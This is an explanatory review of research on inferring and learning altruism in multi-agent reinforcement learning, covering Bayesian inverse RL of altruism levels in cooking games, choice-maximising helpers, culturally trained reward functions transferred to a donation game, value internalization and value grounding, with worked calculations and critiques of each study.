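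Both methods are Bayesian. They start from a prior, which is how plausible each combination of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels is before considering the data. They then update the prior according to how well each combination explains the recordings, which gives the posterior. The methods differ in how they measure how well a combination explains the recordings.

### Computing an equilibrium for each guess

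The direct method guesses every agent's intrinsic rewards and λ, then combines them into effective rewards for each observed group. It computes the quantal response equilibrium for these rewards and scores the guess by how probable that equilibrium makes the recorded actions. The same guess for an agent has to fit every group the agent appears in.

Computing the equilibrium takes most of the time. When one chef's policy changes, the best responses of the others change too, so the program has to keep updating the policies until they all stop changing. It repeats this after every adjustment to the guess.

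The method also needs the equilibrium to be unique. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out that one Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, can fit many reward structures. They add entropy regularisation to obtain a single equilibrium. Even with this regularisation, two fairly consistent cooks who want to choose the same side of an aisle have several equilibria. The direct method may then compute one that the cooks aren't playing and reject the correct rewards.

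### Inferring the policies first

The second method, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider their main contribution, first estimates how each group behaves, without considering rewards. It draws a sample of policies that could plausibly have produced the recordings. These policies are nearly the same in states with many recordings and differ more in states with few.

Next, it scores each candidate set of rewards by how stable the sampled policies would be under it. Let Q_i(s,a) be the total effective reward, including entropy bonuses, that agent i can expect from taking action a in state s if everyone then carries on with the sampled policies. The agent's soft response is

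σ_i(a|s) = exp(β Q_i(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q_i(s,a′)),

with the sum running over all actions a′. This is how a softmax agent with the candidate rewards would want to act, given what everyone is doing. The policy stability gap compares it with what the agent actually does:

Δ(π) = max over i of Σ_s Σ_a π_i(a|s) log(π_i(a|s)/σ_i(a|s)).

The sum over actions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The formula adds up each agent's divergences over all states and takes the largest total. A gap Δ of zero means that the policies form a quantal response equilibrium under the candidate rewards. The candidate's weight in the posterior is its prior plausibility multiplied by exp(−cΔ), where c sets how strictly the designer expects agents to follow the rule.

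If the cook who passes an onion 18% of the time has no other decision to make, rewards under which she should pass it that often have a gap of zero. Those under which she should pass it half the time have a gap of about 0.22, so with c = 10 they get about a ninth of the weight they would have had with no gap.

Computing this gap takes little computation because the program only has to evaluate policies it already has. The method also allows for agents who are not exactly in equilibrium, whereas the direct method assumes the recorded agents are.

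Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a best-response gap, which measures how much any agent could gain by switching to its best policy. Computing it requires solving for each agent's best policy. In their workshop paper, they note another problem with measuring gains without the entropy bonus. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so its gap is always zero. The stability gap penalises that reward because an agent with nothing to gain would choose all actions equally often, unlike the recorded agents.

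The program cannot try every combination of thousands of unknown rewards, so it uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. This method repeatedly moves all the unknowns a small step towards a better fit and adds random noise. The noise keeps it moving among values that fit well, so the samples also show how uncertain the answer is. Each step uses one sampled policy for each group and a randomly drawn β.

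As a further approximation, the method ignores a scaling factor that varies with the policy. In small games, Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated that this factor mostly varied by less than 20%. They do not formally prove that the sampling converges in their setting.

### Random games

The first tests used randomly generated games with 512 states, five actions and three players. The players came from a pool of four agents, so there were four possible groups of three. Each agent had a λ between −5 and 5 and an intrinsic reward of 1 for some randomly chosen state-action pairs. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or 50 from each of the four.

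Villin and Dimitrakakis compared their methods with Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL) and Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MAAIRL). They adapted both to the altruism model but not to data from several groups. To compensate, they gave both the true β, which their own methods were not given. The table shows the mean squared error in λ over ten repetitions, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

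| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

If random guesses are drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 means the estimate of λ is off by about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 means it is off by about 2.4. The policy-first method with four groups is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a hostile agent from a kind one, but often not a mildly spiteful agent from a selfish one. It also had the lowest error for intrinsic rewards, about 1/23 of MAMQL's.

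Some of its lead over the two baselines comes from learning from several groups, but even with one group, its error in λ is less than half of MAMQL's.

The direct method's result with a single group is surprising, because the theory suggests one group shouldn't be enough. It may have worked because the simulated agents behaved exactly as the method assumes. The prior and the limits on rewards also supply information that the theorem doesn't use. But the method is slow, taking about 6,200 seconds per run with four groups, compared with 384 for the policy-first method.

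It was also less reliable in a second set of games, which had 16 states and four players drawn from a pool of six agents. Its results there got worse as the number of recordings grew, probably because equilibria become harder to fit to a larger dataset. The policy-first method improved considerably once it had five groups. More groups were not always better, because the total number of recordings was fixed and each additional group left fewer recordings per group.

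The results also depended on the prior over rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied how strongly this prior pulled rewards towards its centre, and both methods performed poorly when the pull was very strong or very weak. With almost no pull, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses, so even recordings from several groups did not determine the rewards without the designers' assumptions. The prior on β made little difference.

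### An assistant for the surly kitchen

These random games test whether a program can recover rewards and altruism levels, and the kitchen experiment tests whether it can use them to act with an attitude that none of the demonstrators had. All three chefs have a λ drawn between −0.25 and 0. Each method receives 1,000 recordings, either all of chefs 1 and 2 working together or divided among the three pairs of chefs.

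The program then replaces chef 1 or chef 2. It maximises the replaced chef's effective reward, using the inferred intrinsic rewards and a λ that the designers set between −8 and 8. The remaining chef now acts selfishly, with a λ of zero, and pursues their true intrinsic reward. Their behaviour therefore also differs from the recordings, though their intrinsic reward is unchanged.

The behaviour cloning baseline copies the replaced chef and has no λ to set. Villin and Dimitrakakis left out the direct method and the best-response gap because they would have taken too long. They repeated the experiment five times, with these average errors:

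| Method | Altruism | Intrinsic rewards | Match to oracle's policy | Chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, three groups | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first, one group | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

Lower is better in every column. The third column is based on the average KL divergence from the oracle's policy. The last column compares how well the remaining chef does with the program and with the oracle, averaged over the whole range of λ.

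With recordings of all three pairs, the policy-first program closely matched the oracle at every level of altruism. When λ was high, the chef did almost as well with it as with the oracle. So in this kitchen, recordings of mildly antisocial behaviour were enough to build an altruistic assistant.

The designers, however, supply the altruism when they set λ. The program learns from the recordings only what each chef wants. The same learned rewards would make an equally accurate saboteur, since the close match to the oracle extends to λ = −8.

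Inferring rewards was less successful with only one group. The resulting policy was further from the oracle's than a clone of the chef was (0.340 against 0.188), but it left the remaining chef's results closer to those with the oracle than the clone did (0.330 against 0.548). These two measures can disagree because a policy may differ from the oracle's in many states that hardly affect the chef, while a clone may be close in most states and still block the pot at the wrong moment. The clone also acts the same way whatever level of altruism the designers ask for.

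MAMQL shows that kindness can fail to help when the reward is wrong. As the designers raised λ, the program gave more weight to something the remaining chef didn't want, so the chef gained nothing and in some cases did worse. This is like the assistant that withholds onions from a partner it wrongly believes dislikes them. MAMQL had recordings of only one pair, so this result doesn't show how it would do with all three.

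### How narrow were the recordings?

The chefs were only slightly antisocial. A chef with λ = −0.25 will give up one unit of reward only if a colleague loses more than four as a result. Chefs this close to selfishness mostly reveal their own wishes, so it is fairly easy to separate those wishes from spite.

The error in λ supports this. If random guesses again range from −5 to 5, the kitchen error of 0.008 corresponds to missing λ by about 0.26, slightly more than the whole range from which the chefs' levels were drawn. Assuming that every chef was selfish would have given a smaller error, about 0.0025. So the experiment shows that the method doesn't mistake mild spite for something much stronger, which was enough to get the chefs' wishes roughly right, but it doesn't show that the method can detect mild spite.

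A useful comparison would have been a learner that sees all three pairs but assumes λ = 0 throughout. If it did as well, the improvement would be due to the variety of partners rather than to inferring altruism. The random games included strongly hostile agents, with λ as low as −5, but in those games Villin and Dimitrakakis measured only how well the methods recovered rewards and altruism levels. They did not build helpful assistants from the recordings of these agents.

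It is also unclear how much of the kitchen the recordings covered, because this depends on how randomly the chefs acted. The appendix gives β = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. With these values, the chefs would be close to random under the softmax formula as printed in the peer-reviewed paper. The surliest chef's effective reward ranges from −0.25 to 1, a span of 1.25, so the long-run values of two actions can differ by at most 1.25/(1 − 0.9) = 12.5. Entropy bonuses don't raise this limit, since an agent can earn the full bonus from any state by acting at random. Multiplying 12.5 by β gives 0.625, so this chef would be at most e^0.625, or about 1.9, times as likely to choose one action as another in the same state.

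Under this reading, no action could be more than 1.9 times as likely as another in the same state, a limit that Villin and Dimitrakakis don't report but that follows from their settings. Each of the five actions would therefore have a probability between 12% and 32% in every state. The chefs would wander through much of the kitchen, so the recordings would show a narrow range of attitudes but vary widely in almost every other way.

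There are good reasons to doubt this reading, though. The workshop version uses the same value of 0.05 in its kitchen, but its formula divides by β, so larger values mean more random behaviour. The later version uses a prior that favours small values of β and describes this as assuming that demonstrators are mostly consistent, which makes sense only if small values mean consistent behaviour. If the experiment still divided by β, the chefs had an inverse temperature of 20.

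Suppose a chef can deliver a dish in ten steps, or in twelve after a step in the wrong direction. The right and wrong steps differ in value by about 0.07. If the formula multiplies by 0.05, the right step is 0.3% more likely than the wrong one. The recordings contain about 300 visits per state on average, far too few to detect that difference in any one state. If the formula divides by 0.05, the right step is nearly four times as likely as the wrong one.

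The second reading therefore fits the reported accuracy better, and it should be possible to confirm it from the published code. If it is correct, the result is also more impressive, because purposeful chefs leave more of the kitchen unvisited than random ones do.

Other conditions were favourable under either reading. The demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the assumed model exactly, and the program had an exact description of the dynamics. It worked in the same kitchen as before, with a chef whose behaviour it had already observed, so its reward estimates never had to apply to a new layout or an unfamiliar chef.

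The kitchen was the largest that fitted into the graphics card's memory, and Villin and Dimitrakakis leave larger environments and unknown dynamics to future work. There doesn't appear to be an independent replication yet. The workshop version offers some support from a simpler kitchen with 390 states, where three agents had the same intrinsic rewards and λ values of 0, 0.5 and 1. With more than 100 recordings, the method estimated the rewards accurately, and its estimates of λ converged to the correct values. With only two agents, who form a single group, its estimates of λ were worse than random guessing even with many recordings. But the workshop version is by the same researchers, and its demonstrators also behaved as the model assumes.

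### Helping by widening someone's options

An assistant can also help without inferring what its partner wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to increase the options of another agent, the leader, without using demonstrations of helpful behaviour or the leader's rewards.

They justify this with a 2019 result by Turner and colleagues, which shows that in environments with certain symmetries, more reward functions favour an action that keeps many future states available than one that leaves only a few. An assistant that knows nothing about its partner's goals therefore has a good chance of helping if it keeps more states within the partner's reach. This holds on average over many possible goals, but not necessarily for any particular one.

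Franzmeyer and colleagues define three measures of choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice also considers how likely each of these states is. It equals −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. If four cells are equally likely, it is log 4, or about 1.39, and if only one cell is possible, it is zero.
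- Immediate choice looks one step ahead and applies the same formula to the probabilities of the leader's next actions.

The helper maximises the discounted total of one of these measures. Since the state includes the helper's own position, the helper could increase entropic choice just by moving at random. To prevent this, the calculation treats the helper's actions as given, so only variety in the leader's future counts.

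The first experiments took place on a small grid. In one scenario, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. With short horizons and a low discount factor, it did nothing useful and the leader failed.

In another scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. With a high discount factor and a long horizon, the helper stayed out of the leader's way. With the same discount factor but a short horizon, it blocked the entrance because the corridor offered the leader few options, even though the apple was the only thing the leader wanted.

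A helper using an earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, had similar trouble. It opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, but at that setting it also blocked the corridor. A helper trained on the leader's actual reward succeeded in both scenarios.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then used immediate choice, which takes less computation, in two larger environments. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. With a randomly acting partner, the leader had 19% of the maximum immediate choice and earned 4% of the maximum reward. With a cooperative partner, these figures were 55% and 94%. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice was nearly as useful as one trained on the leader's reward.

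In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase a leader's immediate choice protected it from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's reward changes only when it is caught or leaves the playing area, while its immediate choice gives the helpers feedback at every step.

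In both of these games, however, the program computed immediate choice directly from the action probabilities in the leader's policy. An assistant working with a person would have to estimate those probabilities from the person's behaviour. The leader had also been trained on its own reward, so its action probabilities reflected its goals even though the helper had no access to the reward.

Immediate choice can also be a poor guide to what a person needs. A chef holding a finished soup next to the serving hatch has one obvious thing to do, so her immediate choice is close to zero just as she is about to succeed. A chef who has no idea what to do next may have much more of it.

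In the kitchen with the surly chefs, a helper that preserved its partner's options would probably learn to keep away from the pot, and it wouldn't need recordings of several pairs of chefs to learn this. But it would treat a chef who loves cooking much like one who loves delivering, unless their policies gave them different options. Villin and Dimitrakakis's assistant can respond to these preferences by handing onions to the chef who loves cooking and leaving deliveries to the one who loves delivering.

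The two approaches have not been compared directly. Franzmeyer and colleagues left inverse reinforcement learning out of their experiments because it needs expert demonstrations, but the leader's best behaviour depends on a helper that doesn't exist yet. The kitchen experiment avoids that problem by recording the chefs with one another and inferring their goals before the assistant joins them.

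## Does altruism learned from people's play carry over to a new task?

The assistant in the surly chefs' kitchen was altruistic because its designers set λ. Oliveira and colleagues instead tried to learn a degree of altruism from people. They recorded two groups of participants playing a cooking game, inferred a reward function for each group, and gave these functions to programs facing other tasks. Because the demonstrations came from people, there is no oracle to compare the programs with, so the results are harder to interpret than those of a simulation.

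### A kitchen where helping costs time

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked with a chef in each half of a divided kitchen. A chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, filling a bowl with the soup and delivering it. The walk from the onions to the stove is short for the chef on the left and long for the chef on the right. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time away from their own soup, and a round lasts only 60 seconds.

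The participants were 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three rounds with a bot, without knowing it was a bot. In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easier side, and the bot called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, they swapped sides, and the bot passed onions to a randomly chosen half of the participants and none to the others.

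In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. People varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, so the averages were only about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

Participants whom the bot had helped in round 2 shared about twice as much in round 3 as in round 1, while the others hardly changed. One minute of receiving help had an effect comparable to the original difference between the groups. That difference was statistically significant only in round 1.

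### From recordings to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained their programs on round 1 alone. They cut the recordings into traces, each starting when a participant picks up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (about 16%) ended at the bridge. They learned one reward function from all the Latino participants' traces and another from all the White participants' traces. For comparison, they learned a third only from traces that ended in sharing and a fourth only from traces that ended in cooking.

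The traces contain more sharing per soup than the group averages of 0.14 and 0.24. The other 2,482 onions went into the participants' own pots, enough for at most 827 soups at three onions each, so participants shared at least 0.58 onions per soup. The paper doesn't discuss this difference. One possible reason is that participants who gave onions away but delivered no soup contributed traces but had no ratio to include in the averages. If so, the most generous players influenced the reward functions more than the reported averages.

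The reward function is a small neural network that takes 18 numbers describing the current state and returns a single reward. Six of the numbers give the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, and four give the direction the chef is facing. Another four mark where the chef is on the shortest path from the starting position to the stove, if the chef is carrying an onion. The remaining four are yes-or-no features that record whether an onion is on the bridge, whether onions are in the pot, whether the chef has an onion, and whether the other chef has one. Oliveira and colleagues chose all 18 by hand.

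The training method, maximum-entropy deep IRL, follows the usual IRL cycle. It raises the reward for states that people visited more often than the current policy does and lowers it for states they visited less often. The method fits each of the two group reward functions as if everyone in the group were a single demonstrator, so neither function can distinguish a group where everybody shares occasionally from one where a few people share almost everything.

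The path feature also lets the network reward the walk to the stove instead of the soup. The two rewards produce the same behaviour in the original kitchen but, as with potential shaping, may produce different behaviour in a kitchen with a different layout.

### What the sharing ratio compares

To measure how altruistic each reward function is, Oliveira and colleagues define a sharing ratio. They take sharing and cooking traces from the participants' recordings and score every step with the learned reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ratio is

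average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking.

The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio and the non-altruistic agent the lowest. The agent trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, consistent with how the two groups had played. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, because sharing and cooking traces have some rewarded features in common, such as holding an onion.

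The ratio compares the reward for sharing with the reward for cooking, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gives away more onions. Suppose cooking earns an average of 0.7 per step under two reward functions, while sharing earns 0.35 under one and 0.49 under the other, giving ratios of 0.5 and 0.7. A planner that always takes the best action would cook every onion in both cases, assuming the walk back for the next onion earns the same either way. A softmax planner would share more often under the second reward function, but how much more depends on β and on what happens after each onion.

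A press release from the University of Washington, where the study took place, says that the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions than the agent trained on White data. That may well be true, but the paper reports no count of shared onions for either agent. Its evidence is the ratios and one example run for each agent, in which the Latino-trained agent puts an onion on the bridge and the White-trained agent carries one to its own stove.

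### Six rearranged kitchens

For the first test of transfer, Oliveira and colleagues made six new kitchens by moving the chef's starting position, the onion store and the counters. They reused the reward functions learned in the original kitchen, with no further training. In three of the new kitchens, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it, as in the original. In two it took more, and in one about the same number.

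The reward function learned from Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all six kitchens. Both reward functions had relatively high ratios in the kitchens where helping was quick.

Ten of the 18 inputs depend on where the chef is, so a network that had mostly learned to value certain places might not have shown the difference between the groups once those places moved. But the test is not very demanding, because the yes-or-no features mean the same thing in every kitchen. The Latino-trained network gives more reward when there is an onion on the bridge or when the other chef has one, so any sharing trace that passes through such states tends to score higher under that network, wherever the bridge is.

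The participants had played only in the original kitchen, so the test can't show whether they would have shared to the same degree in the others. The test also had no cloned policy for comparison. Oliveira and colleagues argue that rewards have an advantage over imitation because rewards can apply wherever the same features recur. But a clone given the same 18 numbers could also act in a rearranged kitchen, and it might have preserved the order of the two groups too.

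### From onions to money

There is no obvious way to apply cloning to the second test, because the test's actions have nothing to do with moving around a kitchen. At each of 100 steps, an agent decides whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the poorer one with 2. Each spends 1 unit per step with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2.

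On average, the agent earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it has spare money mainly after a run of high or frequent salaries. The other agent earns only 0.25 per step, so without donations its balance is usually zero.

The kitchen's reward functions contain nothing about money, so Oliveira and colleagues mapped their features to money by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", where having the resource means having a balance above zero. All four agents get a reward of 1 for having money themselves and differ only in their reward for the other agent having money. Every agent also gets a penalty of 1 when its own balance reaches zero. This penalty was not learned from anyone's play.

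An empty balance costs the agent about 2, made up of the lost reward of 1 and the penalty. If a donation gives the other agent one step with money that it would not otherwise have had, the donation earns w, the agent's weight on the other's funds. Looking only one step ahead, it pays when

w > 2 × (increase in the agent's own risk of an empty balance).

| Agent | w | A donation pays if it raises the risk by less than |
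|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | never pays |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 4 percentage points |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 13.5 percentage points |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 50 percentage points |

Despite these very different limits, the two agents trained on people, White-trained and Latino-trained, would make the same choice at every balance over a single step, assuming no salary is due and the donation leaves the account before the next expense. With 4 units or more, an agent can donate one and still be certain to have money after the expense, so any positive weight is enough. With 3 units, donating raises the risk of an empty balance from zero to 20%, which only the fully altruistic agent accepts. With 2 units, donating raises the risk from 20% to 100%, and none of the agents donates. With 1 unit, the next expense will empty the account anyway, so donating doesn't add any risk.

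The agents differ when they look further ahead. Suppose an agent has 6 units and faces three expenses before the step when it is next paid. If it keeps all 6, it runs out before that step only if all three expenses are 2 units, which has a probability of 0.8%. If it donates one unit, two 2-unit expenses are enough, and the probability rises to 10.4%. The Latino-trained agent would accept this increase of 9.6 percentage points, but the White-trained one would not. In the experiment, the agents could see only the two balances, not how far away payday was, so their policies had to average over many such cases.

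Each agent learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 100,000 episodes. In 100 test episodes, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. Both tended to donate more when they had a lot of money and the other agent had run out. The result held when Oliveira and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes or changed the probabilities of large and small expenses.

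### What the donation game tests

The order of the two agents follows almost entirely from the order of their weights. Let A be the discounted total that an agent receives for its own balance, penalties included, and B the discounted number of steps on which the other has money. Suppose policy 1 is the best one for weight w₁ and policy 2 is the best one for a larger weight w₂. Then

A₁ + w₁B₁ ≥ A₂ + w₁B₂, and A₂ + w₂B₂ ≥ A₁ + w₂B₁.

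Adding the two inequalities gives (w₂ − w₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≥ 0, so B₂ is at least as large as B₁. The agent with the larger weight will therefore keep the other in funds for at least as long. This holds for any two weights, whether they were learned from people's play or made up by a designer.

The finding that depends on people's play is therefore that IRL assigned a larger weight to the other chef's onion for the Latino participants than for the White participants. The donation game shows that a planner can use such a weight in a very different task and behave sensibly, such as by giving when it has money to spare. This is useful, and a cloned policy would have needed some translation of its own to do it. But the program did not discover that onions correspond to money, which is arguably the hardest part of carrying a value over. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can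 introduce bias, and they leave learning general features from many tasks to future work.

Several choices in the translation could reasonably have been different. "Agent has onion" could also have been matched to "I have the resource". An onion on the bridge, to which the Latino-trained network also assigned a higher value, has no counterpart in the donation game. If the penalty for an empty balance had been 5 instead of 1, the loss from running out would have been 6. The limits in the table would then have been about 1.3, 4.5 and 16.7 percentage points, and all the agents would have seemed less generous even though they had learned the same things from people.

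It is also unclear whether the weight on "other agent has onion" measures a wish to help. A training trace ends when the participant puts the onion down, before the bot can pick it up, so a bot holding an onion during a trace must have fetched it itself or received it as an earlier gift. People who share often will spend more time next to a bot that is holding one of their onions. The network could therefore have learned to reward this feature because it accompanies sharing, just as standing at the serving hatch accompanies delivering.

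If the feature reflects concern for the other chef, 0.27 resembles an altruism level λ, since it is the weight on the other chef having the resource relative to the weight on having it oneself. But the method doesn't separately estimate what the other chef wants, so it can't distinguish concern for the other chef from a liking for handing over onions.

No participants played the donation game. Oliveira and colleagues say that future research should test whether Latino and White participants differ in this game as the agents do, and that a mismatch would mean the AI was "culturally misaligned". They also mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. How much a person shares in one game may therefore be a poor guide to how much they share in another. Other researchers study how consistently people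 behave across such games.

### Who played, and for what

The two samples differed in more than their cultural background.

| | Latino participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| Men | 48.2% | 22.1% |
| Politically left | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| Politically centre | 20.9% | 41.1% |
| Politically right | 24.5% | 16.3% |

Gender may explain part of the gap of 0.10 onions per soup between the groups, because men shared more than women in round 1 and the Latino sample had 26 percentage points more men. Oliveira and colleagues describe the gender difference as about 10% and as twice the effect of cultural group. It isn't certain how these figures relate to onions per soup, so only a rough calculation is possible. If men shared 0.1 more onions per soup than women, gender alone would account for about 0.026 of the gap. If they shared 0.2 more, it would account for about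 half.

In the paper's analysis, the Latino participants still shared significantly more after controlling for age, gender and political orientation. This supports the view that the two samples differed for some reason other than gender. But it does not remove the effect of gender from the AI agents, because they were trained on each group's unadjusted traces. The agents trained on the Latino participants learned from about as many men as women, while those trained on the White participants learned mostly from women. Part of the difference between 0.08 and 0.27 may therefore reflect who happened to sign up.

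No money was at stake in the game. Participants on the main recruitment platform received 2 dollars for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so they lost only points by sharing an onion. Oliveira and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and suggest paying per soup in a future study. The lack of a financial stake also weakens the link between the two tasks. In the donation game, the agent can run out of what it gives away, whereas players had an unlimited supply of onions.

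They list other limits. They studied only two groups and one kind of altruistic act, and did not ask participants about their intentions or their beliefs about the other chef. They call the work a proof of concept, which seems right. It gives fairly good evidence that these two samples shared to different degrees in round 1, and that the reward functions IRL learned from their play put the groups in the same order. It gives only weak evidence that either reward function captures a general attitude of the participants. It also doesn't support conclusions about Latino or White people in general, since the participants were volunteers from online platforms and most of the variation was within the groups.

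### Helping after the rewards stop

A learner can also acquire altruism by being rewarded for it, and then has to keep it when the rewards stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) studied this with simulated agents in *Value Internalization*. A "caregiver" rewards the learner for a while and then leaves. The learner receives the caregiver's reward as a number, so it doesn't have to infer anybody's motives from their behaviour.

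The first experiment placed an agent alone on a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. The agent lost 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The positions of the agent, the square and the obstacles changed every time. An ordinary reinforcement learner became nearly perfect at the task. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the learner's performance quickly fell to zero. This was the correct response to its rewards, since it still lost reward for walking and no longer earned any for reaching the square.

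The proposed remedy is an internal social reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action while the caregiver is present. After the caregiver leaves, the agent continues training on this network's predictions instead of the real rewards. In the solo task, the agent then performed as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The reward model can generalise better than the policy because its task is simpler. The policy has to produce a sequence of moves around the obstacles, while the reward model only has to recognise when the agent steps onto the green square. To test this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and then placed them in grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their internal rewards did significantly better than agents with frozen policies. Their performance did not differ significantly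 from that of agents that kept receiving the true rewards.

In the helping version, a boulder blocks another agent's path to the green square. The learner can pick up the boulder and move it, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the other agent reaches the square. The grids are small mazes, generated so that the other agent can never get there without help. The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. A learner without an internal reward model soon stopped helping, while one with such a model kept moving boulders in newly generated mazes.

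This is more direct evidence that helping carries over than a sharing ratio is, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner measured whether the other agent reached its goal. But the new mazes came from the same generator as the old ones, and the task was always to move one boulder for one agent. They tested the harder change, from one obstacle to five, only in the solo task. The learner also gave up little by helping, because it had no goal of its own. The experiment therefore shows that an agent rewarded for helping can keep helping after the rewards stop, but not how it would weigh another's interests against its own.

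The internal model fails if the caregiver leaves too early. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner showed this in the solo task by training the reward model on a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward kept rising, but the agent reached the green square less and less often. In one example, it walked in loops that the faulty model rewarded. The robot that moved a spoon behind a patient's head failed in the same way.

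Each doubling of the number of observed rewards cut the model's squared error on new examples by a factor of ten. If this trend held over the whole range, using a twelfth of the data would make the error nearly 4,000 times larger. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not repeat the failure in the helping task, so it is unknown how an undertrained helper would behave.

What the caregiver rewards also matters. In the helping task, the reward came when the other agent reached its square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver instead praised the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, a learner with no further understanding would take moving boulders to be the goal. It would then presumably move them even when nobody needed to get past.

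### Learning what a value means, then how much it counts

Linking onions to money by hand required deciding what "having the resource" means in each task. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn this kind of meaning from data in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their first stage, value grounding, learns a reward function for each value, such as sustainability, in a particular task. The second stage learns how much weight an agent gives each value.

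In the grounding stage, someone compares pairs of recordings and states how much better one is than the other on a single value. Let A(τ) be the total reward of recording τ for that value. The comparison of τ with τ′ is a number y between 0 and 1, given by the formula T-REX uses for the probability that one recording is better. T-REX learns only which recording is better, but here the log-odds of y equal A(τ) − A(τ′), so each comparison also gives the size of the difference. Enough linked comparisons determine the total for every compared recording up to a common constant. The sizes are necessary because an agent trades values off against one another. For example, predicting whether a driver will choose a greener route or a faster one requires knowing how much greener and how much faster they are.

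The second stage applies maximum-entropy IRL to the agent's observed behavior, as Oliveira and colleagues did. But the grounded reward functions are already fixed, so this stage learns only one weight per value.

All the agents in the tests were simulated. In one task, a firefighter in a burning building balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving people whatever the risk). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues created six firefighters who weighted these values differently, and recovered every weight to within about 0.002, even when they used the learned meanings of the two values. The learned functions ranked more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of recordings correctly. The conditions were ideal, though, because the second stage received exact visit frequencies computed from each firefighter's policy rather than a limited set of recordings.

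The second task used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers chose routes according to sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The learned policies always produced routes as good as the drivers' own, but the method sometimes misestimated how much weight a driver gave each value. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, while the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447.

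The error arises because faster routes on this network usually save fuel too, so a driver who cares only about time behaves much like one who also cares somewhat about fuel. This makes no difference on the same network, but it would if a new road were equally comfortable, saved one unit of time and used four more units of fuel. The driver would take that road because fuel doesn't matter to her. A planner with the learned weights would not, since the extra fuel counts for 4 × 0.148 = 0.59 and the time saved for only 0.447.

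The kitchen game has the same weakness. A chef who shares an onion puts it on the bridge, and the other chef has it shortly afterwards, so the recordings may not show whether the participant cared about putting the onion there or about the other chef having it. The donation game uses only the latter, and a network that had divided the credit differently between the two would have given the donating agent a different weight.

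A grounding stage could in principle replace the translation that Oliveira and colleagues made by hand. People could compare how helpful players are in kitchen recordings and then in episodes of the donation game, and a program could carry the weight a person puts on helpfulness from one task to the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not try this because their two tasks involve different values. Their model also assumes that everyone understands each value in the same way and that nobody wants less of any value, so it cannot represent spite.

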